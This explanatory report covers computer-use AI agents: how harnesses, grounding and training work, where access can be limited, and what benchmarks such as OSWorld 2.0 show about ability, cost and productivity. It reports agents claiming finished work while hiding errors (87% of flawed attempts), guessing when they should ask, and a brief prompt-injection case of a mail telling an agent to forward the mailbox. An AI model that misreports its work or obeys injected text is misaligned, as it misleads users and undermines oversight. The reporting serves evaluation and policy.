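# Access controls and regulation for AI systems that operate computers

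## How AI systems operate a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that follows instructions in ordinary language to carry out tasks on a computer, and chooses its own steps. For example, an employee types "claim my train fare and hotel for the Leeds trip", and the agent opens programs, reads the screen, clicks, types and runs commands until it has submitted the claim. It works in the same programs as the employee and usually under the employee's name. This makes it useful, but also causes most of the difficulty in deciding what it should be allowed to do.

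Computer-use agents resemble two older kinds of software, chatbots and scripted office automation. A chatbot answers in text and leaves the person to act on the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer et al., March 2026) excludes systems that only give advice, but includes a system that writes a script if the script then runs and operates the interface. Scripted office automation, known in the industry as robotic process automation, does act, but it follows a sequence that somebody fixed beforehand, and a moved button can break it. A computer-use agent works out the sequence each time. Microsoft uses this as the selling point for its version, which is part of Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents: "If a person can use an app or website, computer use can too." This is a vendor's promise, but it fairly describes what the whole field is trying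 to achieve.

### From research systems to products

Research on such agents goes back to at least 2009. According to Sager and colleagues, it centred for more than a decade on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers turned to building agents on large general-purpose models of language and images, and the number of publications rose steeply. Anthropic released a beta version of computer use to developers in October 2024. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on launch day that developers could now give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a screenshot and get back the coordinates of a point in it. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a research preview that worked inside its own browser. The launch announcement, *Computer-Using Agent*, described the underlying model as able to use software without a special connection to it.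 That May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's first model, a version of GPT-4o, with one built on its o3 reasoning model.

By spring 2026, Microsoft's preview let users choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *ClawGUI* (2026) credits the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with driving a growing body of research on agents that type commands instead of clicking. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 new training for this kind of work, according to the June 2026 version of its *Computer use* guide. Anthropic's August 2026 toolset dropped the beta label, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists it as generally available on the newer Claude models. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation lists support across the current range, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI supports computer use in its GPT-6 generation and will also host the browser for customers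 who do not want to run their own.

### The observe-and-act loop

An AI model operates a computer indirectly. It receives text and images and returns text, including requests for actions such as a left click at given coordinates. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends it screenshots, carries out the requested actions and enforces limits. The supplier develops the model or agent and offers it to others, while the deployer is the person or organisation that uses it on its own machines and accounts. In the basic form of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, the deployer runs the harness.

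A run begins when the harness sends the model the instruction and a list of possible actions. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations, waiting, taking a screenshot and zooming in on part of one. The model's first action is often to take a screenshot. The harness captures the screen, shrinks the image if it is too large, and sends it to the model. The model then returns one action or a short batch, such as clicking in the search box, typing three words and taking another screenshot. The harness performs these in order and stops at the first failure, because if the click failed, the words would go into whatever field was active. The harness then sends the model a report of which actions worked and which did not, along with the new state of the screen, and the cycle repeats.

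The run ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting another action, or when the harness reaches a limit. Anthropic's sample code allows ten rounds by default, and OpenAI's allows twenty. A finished run may still have failed. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking, and OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely only on the model's closing message.

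Because every action passes through the harness, the harness can block any of them. In an extreme example from OpenAI's tutorial, the code for a fictional parcel-pickup page accepts only screenshots and left clicks inside one particular control. Anthropic notes that a single batch of actions can complete a multistep operation, so a developer who wants a person to approve consequential actions has to place the check before each action.

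Besides screenshots, a model can be given the accessibility tree, a structured description of a page or window that exists mainly for the screen readers blind people use. Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree* documentation lists roles, names, values and states as the information the tree holds. An entry might record that an element is a link labeled "Getting started". Anthropic's *Browser use tool* adds a reference number to each element, so the model can request a click on that reference without locating the element in a picture. The reference still works if the layout shifts, and reading the tree often uses fewer resources than processing a screenshot. Where the tree has no useful information, such as in remote-desktop windows, embedded video and pages that draw their own graphics, the model goes back to screenshots and coordinates. According to OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools*, its browser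 tool also supplies both a tree and screenshots.

### Finding the right button

A model that receives only a screenshot has to convert "the Submit button" into a pair of screen coordinates. Researchers call this grounding, and for some years it was the weakest part of these systems. A model could describe a screen well and still miss a button by a few millimetres when it clicked.

*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways for a model to find where to click. In the simplest, the model states the coordinates directly. In another, a separate detector draws numbered boxes around everything that looks like a control and the model picks a number, which fails if the detector misses the right control. Some researchers take the location from the model's attention, meaning the parts of the image that weigh most in its internal calculation, but the peak can fall beside the icon.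 Others enlarge the area around a first guess and have the model try again, but a bad first guess can crop out the target. In *GUI-Lens*, the model instead chooses which region to enlarge, repeats this until the target is clear, and checks the marked spot against the instruction before returning the click. In *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), one model decides to click "blue submit button", a second, specialised model converts those words into coordinates, and a checker reviews the result.

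AI systems have quickly become better at clicking the right place on a screen. The usual test is ScreenSpot-Pro, which *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes as 1,555 tasks on dense, high-resolution screens, with a click counted as correct if it lands inside the target's box. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.8% when stating coordinates directly, and the zooming method raised GPT-5.5's score to 87.9%. *GroundAnything* (September 2026) reports 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, about one click in fifteen still misses on the hardest screens, which matters a good deal when a miss could press "Submit" instead of "Save draft" next to it.

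Instructions that depend on position remain harder. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested nineteen models on pairs of instructions that differed only in a relation such as "left of" or "above", which changed the correct element. No model placed more than 32% of its clicks in the correct box. When the two candidates were marked on the screen, accuracy in choosing between them rose by 35 to 57 percentage points, so much of the difficulty was in locating the candidates.

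### Screen, command line or programming interface

An agent does not always have to click, because many programs accept typed commands and some offer a programming interface (API), a defined set of operations that other software can call. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) compare these methods with control by screen in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*. An API is fast and predictable but supports only the operations its builders provided. The command line can do more, since operating systems come with many commands, but a malicious or mistaken command can also do more damage. Control by screen works with any program that has a window, including old ones that offer no other interface, but it requires running the model again for nearly every action.

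Agents work much faster with commands and scripts than with the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 343 desktop tasks chosen because they could be done either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622 seconds per task using the screen and 141 seconds using commands and scripts. GPT-5.4 averaged 288 seconds using the screen. The command-line agent was slightly less reliable, completing 67% of the tasks, compared with 73% and 75% for the two screen-using agents.

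Screen agents are slower and clumsier than command-line agents but succeed more often, and the best explanation so far is that command-line agents lack some of the commands they need. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 tasks, starting files and final checks, and barred the command-line agents from bypassing the exercise with their own code. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. But the command set could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks, because nobody had written commands for the rest. After the researchers filled the gaps, command-line success rose to 69.3%. They acknowledge that this figure is an upper bound, because they used the test's own checks to find the gaps. Of the 80 command-line failures they examined, 93.8% came from missing or faulty commands, while screen agents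 mostly lost their way in long sequences of menus and dialogs.

So the command line is reliable where someone has built it, and the choice of tasks can determine the result of a comparison. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that command-line agents led by 27 to 47 points, with about half the steps, on 45 phone tasks picked to suit them. The case for programming interfaces rests more on argument than on matched trials like these, but the argument is strong because a call either succeeds or returns an error, which leaves little room for mistakes like a misplaced click.

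In practice the routes are merging. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to switch between screen and commands within one task. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, it scored 16.8 points higher than with screen-only control and took 57% fewer steps. OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short programs that operate the mouse and keyboard, and keeps the click-by-click tool as an alternative. This makes supervision harder, because a person can watch a cursor move and interrupt it, but command-line work is opaque to the user, as *ClawGUI* points out. A restriction that covered only agents that return one click at a time would also not cover the method OpenAI recommends.

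### How suppliers train these models

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate recorded examples, each a series of screens with the action that followed. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* says this stage teaches the model to read a screen and click accurately. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that imitation alone works poorly on long tasks, because small errors compound and the recordings seldom show how to recover from them. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks on large numbers of virtual desktops. A program checks the final state, such as whether a file exists or a cell holds the right number, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *CUA-Master* (2026) describe versions of this stage.

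The recordings can also be machine-generated. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on 22,500 recorded human sessions cut one model's OSWorld score from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%, while training the same model on examples drawn from 93,000 machine-generated sessions raised it to 45.0%. The second stage of training matters more for restraint, because a check on the final state rewards only completing the task. The model gets no reward for stopping to ask, or for leaving an unrelated file unopened, unless the trainer adds one.

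### One expense claim, step by step

The employee from the opening keeps receipts in a webmail account and files expenses on the employer's website. The example is invented, but Microsoft's documentation uses a similar one, in which the agent opens, fills in and submits a web timesheet. A plausible run of the expenses example looks like this.

| Step | What the agent does | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
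| 1 | Opens the webmail page and searches for the two receipts | Private data, through a login already active in the browser |
| 2 | Opens both messages, reads dates and amounts, saves the attachments | Private data |
| 3 | Opens the calendar to confirm the purpose of the trip | Private data |
| 4 | Goes to the expenses site and signs in | A login |
| 5 | Starts a claim and types in dates, amounts and a cost code | Data leaves for the site; the draft is still open to correction |
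| 6 | Uploads the receipts | Private files leave for the site |
| 7 | Takes a screenshot and compares the totals with the receipts | Nothing new |
| 8 | Clicks "Submit" | Irreversible in practice: a signed claim goes to the finance department |

The search in step 1 brings up more than two receipts, and the screenshot sent to the supplier's model includes everything else on the screen. Steps 1 and 2 also expose the agent to text written by strangers. If a message contains an instruction to forward the mailbox somewhere and the agent follows it, the employee is the victim of a prompt injection.

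Different parties can hold the password needed for step 4. In its guidance, Anthropic allows developers to put the username and password in the model's instructions, but warns that working inside logged-in applications increases the risk from prompt injection. Microsoft stores the credentials separately and supplies them when a sign-in page for the named site appears. The employee could also sign in by hand.

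OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, so by its definition the first consequential act is step 5. That is earlier than step 8, which looks like the dangerous step and is the obvious place for a confirmation step, where the agent must stop until a person approves the next action. Deployers can also remove this confirmation step in their instructions to the agent. Microsoft's advice on drafting instructions includes a model sentence telling the agent to select Submit, followed by "No need to ask for permission." If the expenses system had a programming interface, steps 5 to 8 might shrink to a single call, and any approval would have to come before it.

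### Where someone can limit access

Limits on what an AI system can do on a computer could come from the model, the product, the machine, the account, the website or the law. These limits differ in who controls them and which of the system's steps they apply to.

A model's supplier can train it to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does in limiting Claude's ability to create accounts and post on social platforms. The supplier can also offer computer use only to users it has identified or vetted, which is called gated access. Neither control is secure once the supplier publishes open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run outside the supplier's control. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an open-weight computer-use model.

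The product consists of the harness and its settings, which the supplier and the deployer both control. File upload is off by default in Anthropic's browser tool, so step 6 fails until a developer turns it on. The product also includes step limits, lists of approved sites and the confirmation before step 8.

The deployer can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated machine or account in which its actions cannot reach other systems. This protects the employee's other files but does little about steps 1 and 8, because the task needs the mailbox and the expenses system, which are both outside the sandbox. Limiting the permissions of the agent's account works better for those steps. Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its present task needs, would let the agent's login read one mail folder and draft a claim but not submit it. Few agents run that way at present,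 and Gong and colleagues observe that agents hold permissions comparable to the user's own. Microsoft also warns that if the builder of an agent shares it with the default credentials in place, anyone who uses it can act with the builder's access on that machine.

The owners of the webmail service and the expenses site can block agents or admit them on conditions, provided they can recognise them. A browser or agent sends each site a user-agent string, a label naming its software, but this label is self-reported. The network address may not help either. Anthropic notes that when the browser runs on the deployer's equipment, sites see the deployer's network identity. An agent in the employee's own browser can therefore look very much like the employee.

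The law can apply to all of these people at once, but it acts more slowly. It can require a supplier to vet its customers or a deployer to keep records, and it can settle whether a website may exclude an agent sent by one of the site's own users. Although a statute can't block the click at step 8 as it happens, it can decide who bears the loss if the claim turns out to be false, which gives that party a reason to have a person approve the click first.

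## Measuring what these systems can do

Applying a rule only to agents above a certain level of ability requires a way to measure ability. Suppliers usually offer a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of tasks that a program can check. In 2026, some scores supported the conclusion that agents had solved office work on a computer, while others supported the conclusion that they were far from solving it. Both conclusions have good evidence because they concern different tasks and count success differently.

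### OSWorld-Verified and the human baseline

*OSWorld*, released in April 2024, contains 369 tasks on real operating systems, involving web and desktop programs, files, and combinations of these. The median task takes a person about two minutes. When the agent finishes, a script checks the final state of the machine and records only a pass or a fail.

Checks of this kind break easily. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that maintains the OSWorld benchmark, put the tasks through four rounds of review before release and still collected about 300 reports of problems. Some arose because websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. The repaired version of the benchmark is called OSWorld-Verified.

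People complete about 72% of OSWorld tasks (gentic.news, a site that tracks agents, gives 72.4%). In July 2025 the best model working without extra software scored 43.9%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. By August 2026 fifteen entries were above the human figure. Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 83.4%, while an agent that can also run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, had reached 90.2%.

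This doesn't show that agents are better than people at computer work in general, and the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents from each other. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of the original tasks need only a command line, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. About 10% contain errors that make them invalid. If that share still holds in the repaired version, the highest achievable score is about 90%. Most entries also come from a single run. With 369 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be due to chance.

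The score also depends heavily on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of the tasks by itself, just under the human figure, and 81.5% inside agent software from the company Pointer. Suppliers adjust their own harnesses too. According to gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.8% after Anthropic fixed its zoom tool and let the model write eight times as much per turn. Steel.dev, which collects published results, notes that Opus 4.8 also used a revised harness to score 83.4%. Even if a supplier reports a low score, a customer may therefore get better results from the same model.

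### OSWorld 2.0 and two ways of counting

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*. It has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, each a request for a click, a command or some other action. Tasks in the original OSWorld took about 30 steps.

One of the workflows is an expense claim, much like the train fare and hotel in the last section but closer to real office work. The agent has to follow a PDF guide to an old reimbursement portal, work out the right amount from untidy receipts, match them to a mailbox and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user, played by a second AI model, can clear up. The researchers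 host all 31 websites themselves, so the bank and the mailbox start in the same state every time.

A program compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score gives credit for checkpoints that pass even when others fail. Ordinary code decides most of the points. An AI model decides the remaining 11.5%, which involve judgments such as whether an email suits its context.

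In the June results, the best agent had a strict completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen quickly since then, but the newer ones come from several sources and were measured under different conditions. Snorkel AI, which worked with the lab on the benchmark, lists both measures on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. Steel.dev adds the suppliers' own figures, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results on a subset that works without the internet.

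| Agent | Strict | Partial | Where the result comes from and what differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0*, official settings |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, official settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's test of its own agent, from Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's test in its own harness, August version of the tasks, from Steel.dev |
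| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort, no reason given for the difference |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's test, modified tasks and grading, from Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google's test, offline subset, best of three runs, from Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |

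By the most favourable figure, the strict completion rate has roughly doubled since June, but the best agent still leaves more than half of the workflows unfinished. Finer comparisons are unreliable because the two Opus 5 rows differ by 13 points despite having the same stated settings. Snorkel AI also lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, seven points above Meta's own figure.

Anthropic's modifications also seem to have raised scores. Steel.dev lists partial scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Fable 5 from Anthropic's earlier tests. The website Tabbit, reproducing figures from the Fable 5.1 release, gives 75.4% and 72.9% for the same two models. The models had not changed, so the new tasks and grading probably account for most of the five-to-seven-point increase. OpenAI rejected the modified version for its own comparison and used official settings for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the offline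 subset, 2.4 points behind Astra.

Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel.dev lists a result for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest substitute on Snorkel AI's site is Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of professional work on which the two models pass 46.9% and 47.5% of tasks, respectively. It measures computer use less directly, because XLANG Lab found that graphical software was the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks.

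The limit on steps can change how models compare. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% with 150 steps and Opus 4.7 has 20.3%. With 500 steps, both score about 49%. GPT-5.5 takes several actions per step and the Opus run took one, so the shorter limit cut Opus off early. The choice of grader can matter too. In the tests for *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the same Qwen model operated the computer, played the user and judged the items that code could not check. The model also had a command line, which the main official runs lacked.

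### Why long tasks are so much harder

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and fails the task if it fails any step. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99.5%, the agent completes about 86% of 30-step tasks but about 20% of 318-step tasks.

To complete half of the long tasks, the agent would need to succeed on 99.78% of steps. That improvement would raise its score on the short tasks only from 86% to 94%. A regulator who tracked only short tasks could therefore see a modest gain and miss that the agent now completed more than twice as many long ones.

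The 86% is close to Fable 5's real score on OSWorld-Verified, and the 20% is close to Opus 4.8's on OSWorld 2.0. This is mostly coincidence, because the scores come from different models and real agents violate both of the formula's assumptions.

A failed step usually doesn't ruin the task, because agents recover. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often an agent's steps moved it closer to its current subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 made progress on 89.6% of its steps and averaged 67 steps per task. If any step without progress had ruined the task, it would have completed fewer than one task in a thousand, but it completed 77.7%. Some of the unproductive steps were probably harmless, such as waiting for a page to load, but the agent must have corrected many mistakes.

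An agent's errors are not independent. A missed click is visible in the next screenshot, but a misread expense policy can spoil every later step without anything looking wrong. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents dropped constraints from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. Success fell with task length, from 20–24% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on tasks under 45 minutes to zero on those over 163 minutes. Length does not explain all the failures, since both models failed more than three quarters of the shortest tasks.

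The number of steps a task takes also depends on the system performing it. On the same 108 workflows, GPT-5.5 made about 150 tool calls per task, while Opus 4.8 made about 480 when it could send them in batches. A "per step" reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier defines a step.

### Mistakes in the scoring

Benchmarks sometimes record successful runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the screenshots, actions and reasoning from 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The failure verdict was wrong in 15.3% of runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring script rejected its answer,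 and in 4.7% the task was broken.

For OSWorld the share was 17.5%, or 10 of 57 runs. One task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena, a benchmark of office record-keeping, had no wrong verdicts among 24, so automatic checks can work well where the right answer is a value in a known field. If 17.5% of the failures were also wrong for an agent that scores 80% on OSWorld, correcting them would add about 3.5 points. The true correction may be larger for a strong agent, because it will already have passed most of the sound tasks and more of its failures will be on broken ones.

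The audit could not measure how often failed attempts were scored as passes, because its sample contained only recorded failures. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a script that checks only the stops along the way. A driving route through the same stops would pass. Without a similar audit of recorded successes, nobody can say whether scores are too low or too high overall.

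OSWorld-Pro addresses part of this problem by scoring progress within each task. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. A grading model reviews the whole run and marks which subgoals the agent completed. It agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement rate for a second human. Under the main score, a task still counts only if the agent completes every subgoal that human annotators considered possible.

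Opus 5 leads the open-weight MiniMax M3 by much more on OSWorld-Pro (75.7% to 28.9%) than on OSWorld-Verified (83.4% to 75.2%). MiniMax M3 did worst on unfamiliar versions of Linux, where it completed only 10.1% of tasks. Someone who used OSWorld-Verified to judge whether open-weight models had caught up would have been wrong, at least about MiniMax M3. The best open-weight model that Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, scored 55.1% on OSWorld-Pro.

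Their data also cover subgoals that are impossible, for example because a menu option doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on such subgoals, Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 and MiniMax M3 about 81. Pass rates don't capture this difference, which matters for supervision because an agent that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something its user did not want.

### "Solved" and "far from solved"

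The strongest claim of success comes from *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published on 8 December 2026. The firm gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and the files to edit. The agents saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes, and a program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. The firm had meant to publish a benchmark but could not find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough to separate the top models.

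The 98% is a partial score, whereas XLANG Lab based "far from solving" mainly on strict completion, but most of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Under strict scoring, Opus 5.5 would still get at least 96%, because all the points it lost were on two of the 52 tasks, both of which involved following a drawn line. Even the best partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are below 80%. The office tasks state what to do and supply the files, while the OSWorld 2.0 workflows have information hidden in old records, change halfway through, and sometimes require asking the user a question.

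Editing a document to a clear brief can therefore fairly be called "solved". Calling long workflows "far from solved" was fair in June but is now too strong, even though an agent that completes 44% of them still can't do the work unattended. The partial score overstates how useful these results are to an employer. For example, a finance department will reject an expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints if the one it fails is the amount.

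Unattended work is also risky because agents seldom report their mistakes. Of the 400 finished attempts in which an agent lost points on the office tasks, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation. The most common cause of error was misreading values on the screen, so the agent may not have detected the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but the 87% rate would have to fall a long way before users could rely on an agent's report.

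Running a task again helps less than it would if failures were independent. In that case, an agent that got an item wrong one time in ten would get it wrong twice in a row only one time in a hundred. But for four of the models in the office test, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

### Time and cost per task

Agents are now often faster than people on these tasks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and a human median of about 1.6 hours on the full set. The agent times are simulated and include tasks the agent did not finish. On the office tasks, Artificial Analysis estimates 1.5 minutes for Astra and 60 minutes for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, based on how much text each model produces and how fast.

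Cost varies even more, and the price per attempt can be misleading. In the June tests, an attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 workflow cost about $72 with Opus 4.8 and $25.50 with GPT-5.5. Dividing by the strict completion rate gives about $350 and $196 per finished task. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt for its agent, or about $56 per finished task. MiniMax M3 is slightly cheaper, at $52 per finished task, but only because each attempt cost $2.40. It failed about 21 times for every success, and someone would have to check the attempts to find the one that worked.

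A model that scores slightly higher can cost far more to use. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of tasks at $0.51 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56. Scores and costs also depend on how agents do the work. When Artificial Analysis let agents edit office files with code instead of a browser, the top models scored two to three points higher at between a third and a half of the cost. These results don't measure the work's value to an employer, which depends on how much checking and correction it needs.

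### What to ask about a quoted score

A law that applied to any agent scoring at least 50% on OSWorld 2.0 would have covered Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026 if it used the partial score, but would cover nothing in the table above if it used strict completion. Those who track the benchmark also use different measures. Epoch AI charts strict completion, while Steel.dev ranks by partial score because partial scores separate the systems better.

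Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify the measure, the version of the tasks and any subset, the step limit, the tools the agent may use, and the grader. They should also specify how many runs to average, since Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon was the best of three. If a supplier has changed the tasks or the grading, a regulator can ask for a second result on official settings, preferably from someone other than the supplier. Steel.dev notes that reproductions that don't involve the benchmark's authors are still rare.

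Suppliers may have reason to understate a system's abilities to regulators and overstate them to buyers. A supplier that wants to stay below a legal threshold has a reason to test with a short step limit and a basic harness, even though its customers can use longer limits and better harnesses. A regulator should therefore ask for the highest score that a capable outsider could get from the model. A buyer should ask for the average result with the harness, step limit and budget that the buyer will use.

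A buyer should also ask for results on tasks as long and as badly specified as its own, and for the cost per finished task. It should ask about side effects separately, because OSWorld 2.0 reports them apart from completion and an agent may finish a task but leak a password along the way. The most useful figure may be the share of failed attempts that the agent reported as done, which few suppliers quote. If that share is anywhere near 349 in 400, a person will have to check all of the work.

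## Checking the productivity claims

If a person has to check all of an agent's work, the agent saves time only when instructing it and checking the result take less time than doing the job by hand. Suppliers rarely count that time in their claims. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can take on time-consuming tasks "faster than you can", but the times behind that claim come from OpenAI's own demonstrations. OpenAI also says that, with a revised harness, GPT-6 Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol does now. That figure compares two agents, so it doesn't show how much time a person would save by using either one.

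Suppliers also promise that their models can take over whole jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page describes a model that "takes on ambiguous problems for days" and builds financial reports that could take a week of effort. Microsoft promises that an agent can use any program a person can. This is mainly a claim about old software, which a company could then automate without paying anyone to build a programming interface.

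All of these claims concern a task or a job. Employers usually want to know about output per worker, and governments about the output of the economy. A saving on a task doesn't guarantee an increase in either.

### From one task to the whole economy

Dubach (2026), in a blog post on coding tools, estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of software development. If the share is 30%, a tool that doubles the speed of writing code cuts total time by 15% and raises a programmer's output by about 18%. Even if writing code took no time at all, output would rise by only 43%, because people would still have to agree on what to build, review it, test it and release it.

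Output per worker can also rise by more than the task times suggest, because an employee can do something else while the agent runs or attempt work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with helping its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". If so, the models added output without shortening any existing task.

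The effect on the economy depends on what people do with the time they save. If a clerk saves an hour a day and the employer has no more invoices to process, national output doesn't rise until somebody uses that hour for other work. Some gains come at a competitor's expense, as when a freelancer uses an agent to win projects that another freelancer would have done.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 series for signs that AI is transforming the economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no such signs. This is only weak evidence against large savings on individual tasks, because those savings could be confined to a few occupations and the May reading predates the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

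Data on how much people use AI are even harder to interpret. The Stanford researchers found that employment trends in an occupation are correlated with use of AI to automate work, but not with use of AI to assist the worker, so a count of users combines two kinds of use that should be measured separately. Employees may also use AI just to be seen using it. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, published by VibecodedThis, reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use after staff gamed it. It also reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, which shows heavy use but not what Uber got for the money.

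### How much time an agent saves

Let *T* be the time a task takes by hand, *S* the time to set the agent up, *C* the time to check its work, and *p* the probability that it succeeds. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning, then:

expected human time = *S* + *C* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

The average saving is *p* × *T* − (*S* + *C*), so the agent breaks even when *p* equals (*S* + *C*) / *T*.

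The long workflows in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of 96 minutes. This example assumes a task of that length and an invented figure of 20 minutes for set-up and checking. At a strict completion rate of 20.6%, the best result in June 2026, the person spends 96 minutes on average and saves nothing. At 41.7%, Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 on its modified tasks, the person spends an average of 76 minutes and saves 20. The table shows how much the saving depends on the 20-minute assumption.

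| Success rate | Saving if set-up and checking take 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 10 minutes | none | 20 minutes lost |
| 41.7% | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | none |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 37 minutes |

The success rate in the formula must count only fully completed tasks. Anthropic lists 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, but this score gives credit for partly completed tasks, so using it would greatly exaggerate the saving.

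The formula also leaves out the agent's fee. Simular's agent completed 28.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows at $15.70 per attempt. Under the same assumptions, it would save about seven minutes per task, at roughly $130 per hour saved, which is more than many office workers cost.

The formula also assumes that the person has something useful to do while the agent works. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, and someone who watched the whole time would lose 20 minutes on average even at a 41.7% success rate. Another assumption is that a failed attempt does no damage and leaves nothing usable. If the person could reuse half of the work from each failed attempt, the saving at 41.7% would rise from 20 minutes to 48.

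Above all, the formula depends on the person noticing every failure. If they catch only half, they redo half as many tasks, and the recorded saving again rises to 48 minutes. A manager looking only at time sheets could not tell this from the case where half of the failed work was reusable, and would see savings grow as checking got worse. But 29% of all tasks would now be wrong without anyone knowing, and if each took more than about two and three-quarter hours to fix later, the company would have lost time overall by using the agent.

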